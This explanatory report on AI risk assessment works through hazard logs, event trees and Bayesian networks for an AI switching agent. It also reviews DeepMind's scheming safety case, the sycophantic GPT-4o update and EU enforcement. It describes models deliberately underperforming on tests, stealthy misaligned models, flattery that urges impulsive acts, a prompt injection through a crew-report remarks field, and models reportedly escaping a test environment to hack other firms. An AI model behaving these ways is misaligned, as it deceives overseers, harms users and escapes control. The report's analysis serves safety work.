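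For the switching system, this would lose very little. The simulation put the death rate between 0.001 and 0.01 a year, a single tenfold band that an assessor could have chosen in an afternoon without a simulation.

Bands are less useful for choosing between improvements. If the operator persuaded crews to earth the line more often, halving the number of jobs done without an earth, the expected deaths would fall from 0.0045 to about 0.0023 a year. The pathway would stay in the same band, so the report would show no benefit. Bands are also hard to combine. If each of three steps could lie anywhere in a tenfold band, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

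The two methods also treat disagreement differently. The cyber study gave each expert equal weight. In Wisakanto and colleagues' method, assessors who disagree compare their reasons and select the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid understating the risk. This is a sensible precaution when deciding whether a system is safe enough to use, but it can distort a ranking because the least understood pathways will tend to move to the top.

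### Bayesian networks and shared causes

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events and conditions, with arrows from causes to effects. Each item has a table that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. The network can therefore represent one cause that affects several barriers.

Suppose the crew-location record is wrong in 4% of the cases in which the agent drafts a bad order. When it is wrong, both the dispatcher and the interlock always let the order through. When it is right, they rarely do:

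| Crew-location record | Share of bad orders | Dispatcher misses it | Interlock fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 0.96 | 0.0625 | 0.0104 | 0.00065 |
| All bad orders | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0406 |

The dispatcher still misses one bad order in ten, and the interlock still fails one time in 20. If the failures were independent, both would happen together for 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of bad orders. With the shared record, both happen for 0.0406 of bad orders, about eight times as many. With the best guesses of two bad orders a year and a 0.2 chance of no earth, expected deaths rise from 0.002 to about 0.016 a year.

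The network can also take account of new evidence. Suppose the operator learns that the dispatcher has just approved a bad order. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the record was wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong record}\mid\text{approved})=\frac{0.04\times 1}{0.1}=0.4$$

The chance that the interlock will also fail is now 0.0406 / 0.1, or about 41%, so using its average failure rate of 5% would greatly underestimate the risk.

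Jackson, Raman, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using such networks, which can include defences as well as attackers' abilities, to judge whether a cyber threat has crossed a risk threshold. They expect early versions to be fairly small and to answer narrow questions. That is wise because the tables grow fast. An event with ten direct causes, each either present or absent, needs 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 probabilities.

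Like event trees, standard Bayesian networks cannot contain loops, so the analyst can include feedback only by modeling successive periods separately or using another method.

The six-step method already uses a simple Bayesian network, so the two approaches overlap. The cyber study makes the chance of completing a step depend on the previous step and on a benchmark score. It does not make the number of attackers depend on how likely attacks are to succeed, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals.

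If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, or if the model deliberately performs badly, every estimate based on its scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that adding this shared cause of error to the network would affect the results more than any other factor.

### False precision and hidden estimates

Critics of quantification worry that a guess expressed as a number can look like a measurement, as happened with the executive summary of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. An estimate of $162 million in damage could mislead readers in the same way if they aren't told that each factor came from a handful of experts.

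Murray and colleagues reply that vague estimates are harder to correct. Almost any result could seem to confirm a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyberattacks, but if an analyst predicts a tenfold increase and damage barely changes, something in the model is probably wrong. Explicit numbers also help people find the source of a disagreement. Two experts who both call a risk "high" may discover, once they give numbers, that they agree about the number of attackers but differ greatly about the damage.

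An operator who refuses to give a number is still making an estimate. If they run the switching agent without a second source for crews' positions, they are acting as though the danger from a wrong record is acceptably low. Others can't properly challenge that judgement until it is written down.

The reply is most convincing for harms that happen often. The team's ransomware model, for instance, predicts a substantial rise in attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, which security companies should be able to observe. Even then, it would be difficult to prove that AI caused the rise, because models, attackers and defences all change at the same time. For a disaster expected once in 500 years, a few years without one provide almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right.

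A reasonable compromise is to calculate with explicit ranges and report the result no more precisely than the evidence allows. For the switching system, it is more honest to report "between one death in 1,000 years and one in 100, if the barriers are independent" than "0.0045 deaths a year". Stating the condition also lets readers see which assumption to question first.

### Disagreements about validation and scope

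Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 experts did not agree on how to validate AI risk models. Engineers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to predict have not happened, and waiting for one to test a model would defeat the model's purpose.

The participants suggested partial checks. Analysts can vary each input and see how much the result changes, which shows where better evidence would help most. They can also test one step at a time, for example by predicting the result of an uplift trial. Murray and colleagues want to register such predictions in advance. A correct prediction would support the estimate for that step, but not for steps that no trial can reproduce.

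Nine cyber scenarios cover only part of the danger from cyberattacks, so the sum of their results is closer to a minimum than a total. That may be enough to decide which defence to strengthen first, but showing that the overall risk is below a legal limit requires an upper estimate that also covers the missing scenarios. Making each scenario more detailed does not solve this problem, and it takes expert time that could go towards covering more scenarios.

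There was more agreement that the field needs several models instead of one. If models built in different ways all support the same safety measure, a decision-maker can have more confidence in that measure, even if the models' damage estimates differ widely. As with hazard lists, this works only if the teams do not rely on the same sources, which here include benchmarks and language-model estimators.

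Participants also disagreed about using language models as estimators, with some doubting their validity and others seeing few alternatives because so few people understand both AI and the relevant field. Jackson and colleagues point out that the method is partly circular, since it uses AI to judge the danger from AI. A more capable model might forecast better, but it might also be better able to bias the results.

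The participants did not settle how often to update the estimates, but they generally favoured updating them when the evidence changes, not only on a fixed schedule. Reasons to update would include a much stronger model, a new type of attack or a failed assumption. For example, the switching system's estimate is based on crews earthing the line on 80% of jobs, so if an inspection finds that they do so on only 60%, the operator should recalculate the estimate immediately.

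## What goes wrong when one stage is missing

An assessment with carefully drawn pathways can still miss the main danger if nobody searched for the hazard behind it. Without pathway analysis, even a long hazard log can give the operator almost no help in choosing what to fix. The switching system shows both problems, and the missed hazard makes its estimated death rate about 90 times too low.

### The switching system's death rate, corrected

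The event tree for the switching system gave 0.002 deaths a year, assuming that the system's three barriers fail independently. The failure rates for the dispatcher (0.1) and the interlock (0.05) might come from drills in which someone inserts bad orders into the queue. Such drills would normally use a correct crew-location record, so they would measure how well the two barriers work when the record is right.

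Suppose the operator now searches for hazards properly, and an STPA shows that the record can be several minutes old by design. The operator compares the times of crews' moves with the times of switching orders and concludes that one of the two bad orders a year comes from a stale record. That is half of bad orders, far more than the 4% assumed in the Bayesian network.

When the record is stale, the interlock always lets the order through. The dispatcher misses 90% of these orders and catches the rest only by luck, for instance because the crew has just mentioned its new position over the radio. The expected deaths from a stale record are therefore

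$$1\times 0.9\times 1\times 0.2=0.18\ \text{a year}$$

The other bad order comes from the agent's own mistakes, and the original failure rates still apply. It adds 1 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001 deaths a year, bringing the total to 0.181, or one death every five and a half years instead of one every 500.

| Outcome of a bad order | Stale record | Correct record | Total a year | First estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
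| Dispatcher rejects it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Interlock blocks it | 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.19 |
| Line goes live, but the earth protects the crew | 0.72 | 0.004 | 0.724 | 0.008 |
| Electrocution | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.181 | 0.002 |

The third row gives the operator a chance to notice the error before anybody dies. According to the first estimate, a line should go live onto an earth once in 125 years. The corrected figure is about once every 17 months, and people would notice because the short circuit trips protective equipment. The chance of at least one event in the first two years is about 76% with the corrected figure and under 2% with the first estimate, so one event in that time would be a strong reason to doubt the tree.

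The fault tree changes too. Its only minimal cut set for a bad order was {*A*, *D*, *I*, *E*}: a bad order, a dispatcher who misses it, an interlock that fails and no local earth. Let *A* now mean a bad order drafted from a correct record, and let *S* mean one drafted from a stale record. The stale record produces the bad order and also defeats the interlock, so the new cut set is {*S*, *D*, *E*}:

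$$T=ADIE+SDE=DE\,(AI+S)$$

The new set has three events instead of four, and one of them, the dispatcher's miss, is close to certain once the record is stale. An analyst who puts numbers into this formula needs two values for *D*, 0.1 alongside *A* and 0.9 alongside *S*.

More work on the original tree would not have revealed any of this. The Monte Carlo simulation put roughly nine in ten results between 0.001 and 0.01 deaths a year, and the corrected figure is 18 times the top of that range. The experts' ranges reflected their uncertainty about the barriers on the tree, but not the possibility that the tree was missing a cause. Wisakanto and colleagues use the term "unknown knowns" for risks hidden by blind spots in the assessment method. The stale record fits this description because the crews and the radio engineers each knew half of the problem.

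Even 0.181 deaths a year may be too low, because a crew's move affects both the record's accuracy and the chance that an earth is in place. A record that updates every five minutes is wrong just after a crew has moved, when the crew is still testing the line and has not finished fitting the earth. If the earth were missing in half of these cases instead of a fifth, the stale record alone would cause 0.45 deaths a year.

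### A safety case that depended on two abilities

Arguments about the most capable models can have the same kind of gap. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025; conference version 2026) sets out one such argument as a safety case.

The case is about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Its premise is that such a model could cause severe harm only if it were as good at acting unnoticed as the most skilled people and had a basic understanding of its own situation. The researchers tested for both abilities, and they consider the argument valid as long as a model passes fewer than four of the five tests for the first or fewer than nine of the eleven for the second. The best models they tested, which are now several generations old, passed two of the five and three of the eleven,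 so the researchers concluded that those models did not pose severe risks of this kind.

Six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months on the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe how they looked for severe harm that had not required the first ability. They found two examples in ordinary software failures:

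- In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses were $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

The reviewers think both failures depended on access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary controls. Neither required anybody to hide anything. They conclude that an unreliable model could cause severe harm without being misaligned. Tests for the two abilities would not detect this hazard, because a model could fail all 16 tests and still write a faulty update that reaches millions of computers.

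Knight Capital is a weaker example than CrowdStrike. The reviewers set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion, while CrowdStrike's failure meets the threshold. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that severe harm is impossible without a particular ability, but it doesn't show how likely an AI model is to cause such harm without that ability.

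DeepMind could reasonably argue that accidents are outside the paper's scope, since most of the paper concerns models that deliberately and covertly pursue their own goals. However, the main claim in the paper's diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, which is broader. The reviewers had asked DeepMind about this claim before they started, and they understood the breadth to be intentional. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it only as research, in which case the omission of accidents matters much less.

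Phuong and colleagues derived the required level of the first ability by comparing AI models with human employees, and they acknowledge that differences between the two could make that level wrong. They also say their argument is simple and depends on a small amount of evidence. DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft of the review but does not appear to have published a reply.

A structured search for hazards might have caught the problem earlier. According to Barrett and colleagues, the published case describes three threat models in narrative form, with no hazard log listing causes, consequences and severity ratings, and no argument that the list of threat models is complete. It also doesn't define the system's boundary, so the reviewers could not tell whether the case covered the model alone or with its tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which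 has about 185,000 employees. They acknowledge that the missing documents may exist inside the company.

The gap extends beyond DeepMind. Feakins and colleagues find that safety cases for the most capable models concentrate on dangerous capabilities, and they think it is unclear which hazardous events developers should look for. Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case cannot replace building scenarios, because it is not meant to cover them comprehensively.

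Company policies that rely on capability thresholds raise the same question. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) derives its thresholds from the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could cause severe harm. If a model reaches no threshold, Google deems the risk acceptable, because the model should lack the capabilities that those paths require. A path that nobody foresaw has no threshold, so a model could pass every check and still cause severe harm by that path. Google limits the framework to severe risks from high-impact capabilities, leaves other risks to its other safety practices, and continues to look for further areas of risk. A faulty update might therefore come under the company's ordinary software controls, but somebody still has to check that those controls suit code written by an AI model.

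More recent documents at least make the pathways easier to find. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) puts a section on threat modelling before the test results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### GPT-4o: a known hazard with no test

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

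OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff tried the model by hand, and the company ran small A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions.

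None of the tests required for a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made this research part of the launch process. Its tests for hallucination and deception mostly measured progress and did not block releases.

Yet OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's written guidelines for model behavior had an entire section against it. The case is therefore better seen as one where the hazard had been identified but nobody had connected it to a test or a launch decision.

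Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the automated tests generally looked good and users in the A/B tests seemed to like it.

Tracing a pathway might have shown why the A/B tests were weak evidence. For example, a pathway could begin when training rewards the answers users like, so the model learns to agree with people. A user in a manic episode then describes a plan to quit their job and spend their savings. The model praises the plan, and the user carries it out. The barriers to this harm are the other training signals, the tests before release, and the user's friends and family.

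Two of those barriers were weaker than they looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, even though each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The A/B tests also relied on these ratings and other measures of user preference, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on them. The tests shared a source of error with the training, much as the interlock relies on the same crew-location record as the agent.

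OpenAI then announced several changes:

- The launch process would include tests for sycophancy.
- Problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions.
- Hands-on testing would carry more weight in the final decision, and some updates would first go to volunteers.
- The company would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

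The sycophancy tests cover one hazard on the list. Letting testers' impressions block a launch may be more useful, because testers can notice problems that aren't on the list. OpenAI also recognised that it had not paid enough attention to how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A hazard search that started with how people used the product would probably have identified this.

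All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, which gives no estimate of how many people the update harmed, if any. The account is still convincing about the tests, because the company had little to gain from admitting that it overrode its testers' doubts.

### Scores and remedies without a pathway

When a hazard log has no causal pathways, people can rarely explain its scores. Suppose the electricity company scores each hazard from 1 to 5 for severity and likelihood, then multiplies the two. The team gives "agent drafts a wrong order" a 5 for severity, because a wrong order could kill a worker, and a 3 for likelihood, which makes 15. It gives "crew-location record out of date" a 2 for severity, because a late update sounds like a clerical matter, and a 4 for likelihood, which makes 8. The agent's errors therefore rank first.

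A stale record hurts nobody by itself, so its severity depends on what it leads to. Once somebody traces the pathway to an electrocution, the severity score becomes 5 and the total becomes 20, which reverses the order of the two entries. Without the pathway, two people who disagreed about whether to score the severity 2 or 5 would have no sequence of events to check.

The operator who trusts the original scores will probably pay for a more accurate agent. Here is what that would achieve, compared with some alternatives:

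| Remedy | Deaths a year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.181 | – |
| Halve the agent's own errors | 0.1805 | 0.3% |
| Add a second dispatcher who uses the same screen | 0.162 at best | 10% |
| Halve the number of jobs done without an earth | 0.0905 | 50% |
| Give the screen and the interlock an independent crew-location feed | 0.002 | 99% |

Halving the agent's errors would prevent almost no deaths, because those errors cause only 0.001 deaths a year. The figure of 0.162 assumes that each dispatcher has an independent 10% chance of catching the mistake. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the second dispatcher would also see the wrong position.

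The independent feed lets the interlock and the dispatcher again catch orders that the agent drafts from a stale record. Expected deaths from those orders fall from 0.18 to 0.001 a year, which brings the total back to the original 0.002. The feed must be independent, so it can't come from the crews' own reports over the same radio network. Trackers on the crews' vehicles would miss a crew that walks to the next stretch, so beacons worn by the workers would be better.

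If the operator connected the agent to the beacons as well, the agent would draft fewer bad orders, but a fault in the beacons could give the agent, the dispatcher and the interlock the same wrong information, as the old record did.

The table leaves out cost and time. The operator could start enforcing the rule on earths tomorrow, whereas beacons might take a year to install, so there is a good case for doing both. Together they would bring the rate down to about 0.001.

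An operator using the event tree without the stale record would have made the same mistake as with the scores and bought the better agent. In that tree, both bad orders came from causes that left the barriers working normally, so halving the agent's errors might have appeared to cut deaths from 0.002 to as little as 0.001.

Remedies for general-purpose models can also fail to interrupt the pathway to harm. In its first account of the sycophantic update, OpenAI said it planned to give users more control, including a choice of default personalities. This may help people who find flattery annoying, but it would do little for the person in the manic episode, who enjoys the praise and has no reason to change the setting. Other planned remedies, such as training the model away from sycophancy, act earlier in the pathway and don't depend on the user noticing a problem.

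Listing a control in the log is also weak evidence that it works. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many controls for the most capable models are recent, and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions. A pathway at least shows what a control has to do and under what conditions, so someone can test it.

### When one stage is enough

An operator who can remove a hazard completely does not need to trace how it could lead to harm. Suppose red teamers find that the switching agent follows instructions hidden in the "remarks" field of a crew report. The agent needs only the crew's number, the stretch and the time, so the operator can stop sending it the remarks without estimating how often an intruder would try this or which barriers would stop it. The operator should still check what else the field was used for, because if crews had been using it to report that a second crew was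 joining them, withholding it would create a new hazard.

OpenAI removed a hazard in this way when it withdrew the GPT-4o update. It did not have to estimate how many people might act on bad advice before restoring the previous version. The rollback removed the sycophancy that the update had added, but it did not guarantee that the older model was free of the problem.

Removal is harder when the hazard is also the reason for having the system. The electricity company can't remove the voltage from its network, and a developer can't easily remove a model's knowledge of biology without making it less useful to medical researchers.

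An operator may be able to reject a system after only part of the analysis. One well-supported pathway is enough if it leads to an unacceptable number of deaths and nobody can interrupt it. Accepting the system requires much more analysis, because that decision also depends on the hazards the team did not analyse.

Pathway analysis alone can also answer a narrow question about a known hazard. An engineer choosing between two interlock designs can compare how each responds to a bad order without repeating the whole search for hazards. The comparison shows which design handles that fault better, but not whether the switching system is safe.

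Some rules also remove the need to estimate likelihoods. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. For the switching system, a guarantee might be a physical lock that keeps a switch open while a crew holds the key. The operator wouldn't need to know how often the agent makes mistakes. But an engineer would still have to trace how the line could become live, because the lock wouldn't stop a customer's generator from energizing it. Touzet and colleagues think such guarantees are much harder to give for current AI models, whose internal workings their developers do not fully understand.

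### Signs of each gap

Pathways drawn without a proper search for hazards often have some of these features:

- Nearly all of them start from the same sort of event. In the switching system it might be a mistake by the agent, and for a general-purpose model it might be a capability that the developer already tests.
- There is no record of how the team chose the starting points. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a risk register record its scope, its assumptions, the methods of identification and any later changes.
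- People on the team give different answers when somebody asks what the system includes.
- The analyst multiplies the failure rates of several barriers without noting where each barrier gets its information.
- A near miss fits none of the pathways, or happens much more often than they predict.

A list without pathways tends to look different:

- An entry has a severity score but no stated injury or loss to justify it.
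- The same remedy, such as "human oversight" or "monitoring", appears beside many unrelated hazards, and nobody can point to the step that it would interrupt.
- Crossing out a barrier changes none of the scores. If the operator switched off the interlock and every number in the log stayed the same, the scores would not reflect what the interlock does.
- No test, responsible person or decision depends on the entry, as with sycophancy before the GPT-4o update.

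Some of these signs can have innocent explanations. A simple product may have only one serious hazard, so all its pathways should start from that hazard, and a team may not yet have reached an entry added last week. A near miss that happens far more often than estimated is harder to explain away, and the operator should look for a missing hazard before adjusting the probabilities.

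## Judging a finished assessment

An assessment can meet every legal requirement and still omit a causal pathway that leads to someone's death. Laws on the most capable models require developers to look for and assess risks, but contain little guidance on how to do this well. A reviewer therefore needs both knowledge of the legal requirements and a way to check the reasoning step by step.

### The EU's code of practice

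Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (large-scale risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities) to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The code of practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties, and its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers risk assessment. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties.

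Four of the chapter's measures concern the search for hazards, the pathways and the estimates:

| Measure | What developers who sign commit to do | What they can decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, identification | List possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, and pick out the systemic ones; always include four named risks | Which other risks count as systemic |
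| 2.2, scenarios | Develop "appropriate" scenarios for each of those risks | How many, and in how much detail |
| 3.3, risk modelling | Build on the scenarios with methods that are at least "state-of-the-art" | Which methods |
| 3.4, estimation | Estimate the probability and severity of harm | Whether to use numbers or words such as "moderate" |

The four named risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

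An appendix lists 37 possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other conditions. It includes unreliable performance and the level of human oversight, so working through it should lead a developer to consider much more than dangerous capabilities. But a systemic risk must, among other things, be specific to high-impact capabilities. A developer could therefore exclude the risk that its model writes a faulty update for millions of computers, because much weaker models can write faulty updates too. Outside reviewers found a similar gap in Google DeepMind's safety case.

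The chapter's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. It defines best practice as whatever developers accept as working best. Neither definition specifies a risk modelling method, and Jackson and colleagues report that specialists have not agreed on what the state of the art is.

The requirements for testing a model are much more specific than those for analysing pathways. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the attackers in the relevant scenario could. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, and the developer's report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The chapter sets no comparable requirements for pathways, so a developer could offer a fault tree, a Bayesian network or a few paragraphs of narrative under Measure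 3.3, and a regulator would find it hard to show that any of them was inadequate.

This freedom is defensible, since a method chosen in 2025 might already look poor, but it means outsiders can't easily compare the results. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes this problem even for tests of biological risk, where developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

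The decision to release a model can also depend less on the pathways than expected. Under Measure 4.1, developers normally judge whether a risk is acceptable by tiers they define in terms of capabilities. They must also consider the rest of the analysis and add a safety margin, but the chapter doesn't specify how much the pathways should count. A reviewer can ask the developer which finding about a pathway would have changed the decision. If nobody can name one, the pathways probably didn't affect it.

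Measure 7.2 is more helpful to a reviewer because it requires developers to explain why they consider the risks acceptable and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, receives the report with almost no redactions, while the public gets a summary at most.

None of this applies to the electricity company, because the chapter covers models, not the systems that other firms build with them. The switching agent might instead count as a high-risk system, which the AI Act regulates separately. Those rules now start in December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to a Chinese news article on the new phase of enforcement, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

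### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks and to summarise those assessments when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. Jackson and colleagues note that SB 53, like the EU's rules, leaves the methods largely undefined.

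SB 53 concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold makes sense as a limit on legal duties, but a team that applies it while drawing up a hazard log may discard a serious hazard too early.

One framework can serve both the EU and California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU chapter, with some material from SB 53. METR warn that it may not fully comply with either and don't consider it state of the art.

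### Enforcement so far

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

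A harder case had already begun in July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October the AI Office was looking into both OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other firms, and that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches. Euronews headlined its report on the case *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

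The Commission has since asked the two companies how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and how each company changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The last question is the most relevant here because the Commission is treating an incident as evidence about the assessment as well as the model.

In November, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify those declarations. Otherwise, a regulator can check that a report has a section on risk modelling but not whether the modelling is right.

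### What the leading developers publish

Comparisons of company policies go out of date quickly. In July 2025, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matched company practices to the chapter's measures. That November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others with the same measures. Google has since published a new framework, and Anthropic has revised its policy.

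In its more recent documents, Anthropic assesses particular pathways to harm from misaligned models, but its decisions about biological weapons still depend heavily on capability thresholds. Google, in its own more recent documents, starts with the foreseeable paths to severe harm and derives its thresholds from them.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework was more selective at the first stage. OpenAI tracked a type of risk only if it was plausible, severe and measurable, among other conditions, and placed some other risks in a separate research category. It is sensible to require that a risk be measurable before setting a threshold for it, but this is a poor condition for including it in a list of hazards. The sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that a company can study a problem for months without making any release depend on the results.

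Just before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had also explained how its safety, security and transparency work matches the code. A company's own account helps a reviewer find the right document, but it is weak evidence that the document's analysis is good.

Independent reviews are more informative, but each covers only part of a company's work. Outsiders have examined one DeepMind safety case and one of Anthropic's decisions about biological risk. GovAI reviewed multiple developers and found that tests of biological risk mostly concern ordinary public release. Special access programmes, such as Anthropic's programme offering Mythos to approved organisations, get less consistent attention. People in these programmes may face fewer safeguards, so the same model may have a different pathway to harm.

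A reviewer of any of these documents should look for the hazards that the company considered and then dropped, because even detailed published pathways don't indicate what those were.

### Safety cases

Some companies also plan to use safety cases. A pathway model describes how harm could happen, whereas a safety case is an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable for a particular use and setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues.

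For the switching system, the main claim might be that the agent can draft orders for planned repairs, in normal weather and with no more than six crews out, without unacceptable risk to the crews. The argument could rest on four smaller claims:

- The search for hazards was broad enough. The evidence is the log, together with a second team's independent list.
- Enough barriers stand in the way of every serious pathway. The evidence is the event trees and fault trees, and the tests of each barrier.
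- The remaining risk is below the company's limit. The evidence is the estimates.
- The company will notice if any of this stops being true. The evidence is its monitoring.

Nobody can judge the second or third claim without a pathway model. If the pathway model leaves out the stale crew-location record, a well-organised safety case can still reach a false conclusion. A pathway model doesn't require a safety case, and one may show that the system is too dangerous to use.

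Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They also found a published template that offers evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. Suppose the evidence is that the model failed 50 hacking challenges. The missing argument would have to use a causal pathway to explain why a model that fails them could not help with a real attack.

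Safety engineers call a case that only rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a related objection to safety cases. He argues that they make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risk from the start of development.

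This answers only part of the objection. Even when a safety case is careful, its writers knew the conclusion in advance, and they usually work for the company that wants to release the system. A dated hazard log offers some protection if the team wrote it before the argument, because a reviewer can check whether the argument leaves out any inconvenient entries.

### A reviewer's procedure

As in any second search, the reviewer should write a short list of hazards before opening the log. The review itself then consists of four checks:

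1. Follow each hazard to a pathway or to a recorded reason for dismissing it. "The agent no longer receives the remarks field" is a good reason. "The interlock would catch it" is a bad one, because it assumes that the interlock works. "Unlikely" is acceptable only with an estimate and its basis.
2. Follow each step to its evidence, and check that the evidence comes from the right conditions. A drill with accurate crew positions can't support a step in which the position is wrong. If a step has no evidence, the log should state this.
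3. Follow each barrier to a test of independence. Somebody should deliberately disable or corrupt a source of information, power or staff, then see which barriers fail together.
4. Follow each estimate to its assumptions, and recalculate the result with each important assumption changed.

The second check depends on the amount of evidence as well as its kind. Suppose an interlock blocks all 20 bad orders in a test. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>, which is still 5% when *p* is about 0.14, so the test can't rule out a failure rate of one in eight. Supporting a rate of 5% or less with the same confidence would require about 60 blocked orders in a row. The orders also need to differ from one another, because software that handles one situation correctly will usually handle an exact copy correctly too.

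The third check can quickly give a clear answer when barriers share a known source. If freezing the crew-location record makes both the dispatcher and the interlock accept a bad order, they aren't independent. Finding an unknown shared source is harder, but the company can look for its effects. It could insert 200 bad orders into a simulated queue, in a realistic mix that includes some with a wrong record. If the dispatcher misses 10% and the interlock misses 5%, both would miss the same order about once if their failures were independent, but about eight times with the shared record in the earlier Bayesian network. Eight shared misses would reveal the dependence even if nobody knew the cause.

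A reviewer who can't check a whole log should check all the most severe entries and a random sample of the rest. A small sample gives only modest reassurance. If 10 random entries out of 100 have no faults, as many as a quarter of the 100 could still be faulty.

An outsider who has only a published summary often cannot complete a check. The accurate result is then "not shown", because the company may have run the missing test without publishing it.

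### One row for the switching system

Suppose the electricity company has given its line workers beacons that report their positions to the dispatcher's screen and the interlock. The agent still uses the old crew-location record. The company now estimates that orders based on a stale record will cause 0.001 deaths a year, down from 0.18. Here is the hazard's row from the review, turned on its side:

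| Item | What the company recorded | What the reviewer found |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The crew-location record is correct to specification but older than the crew's last move | The log has a pathway for it |
| Pathway | A crew walks to stretch B; the agent drafts an order to energise B; the dispatcher approves it; the interlock lets it through; the crew has no earth in place; a worker is electrocuted | No missing steps |
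| Evidence | Times of crews' moves and switching orders show one such order a year; drills give the barriers' failure rates | Good for planned repairs; no data from storms |
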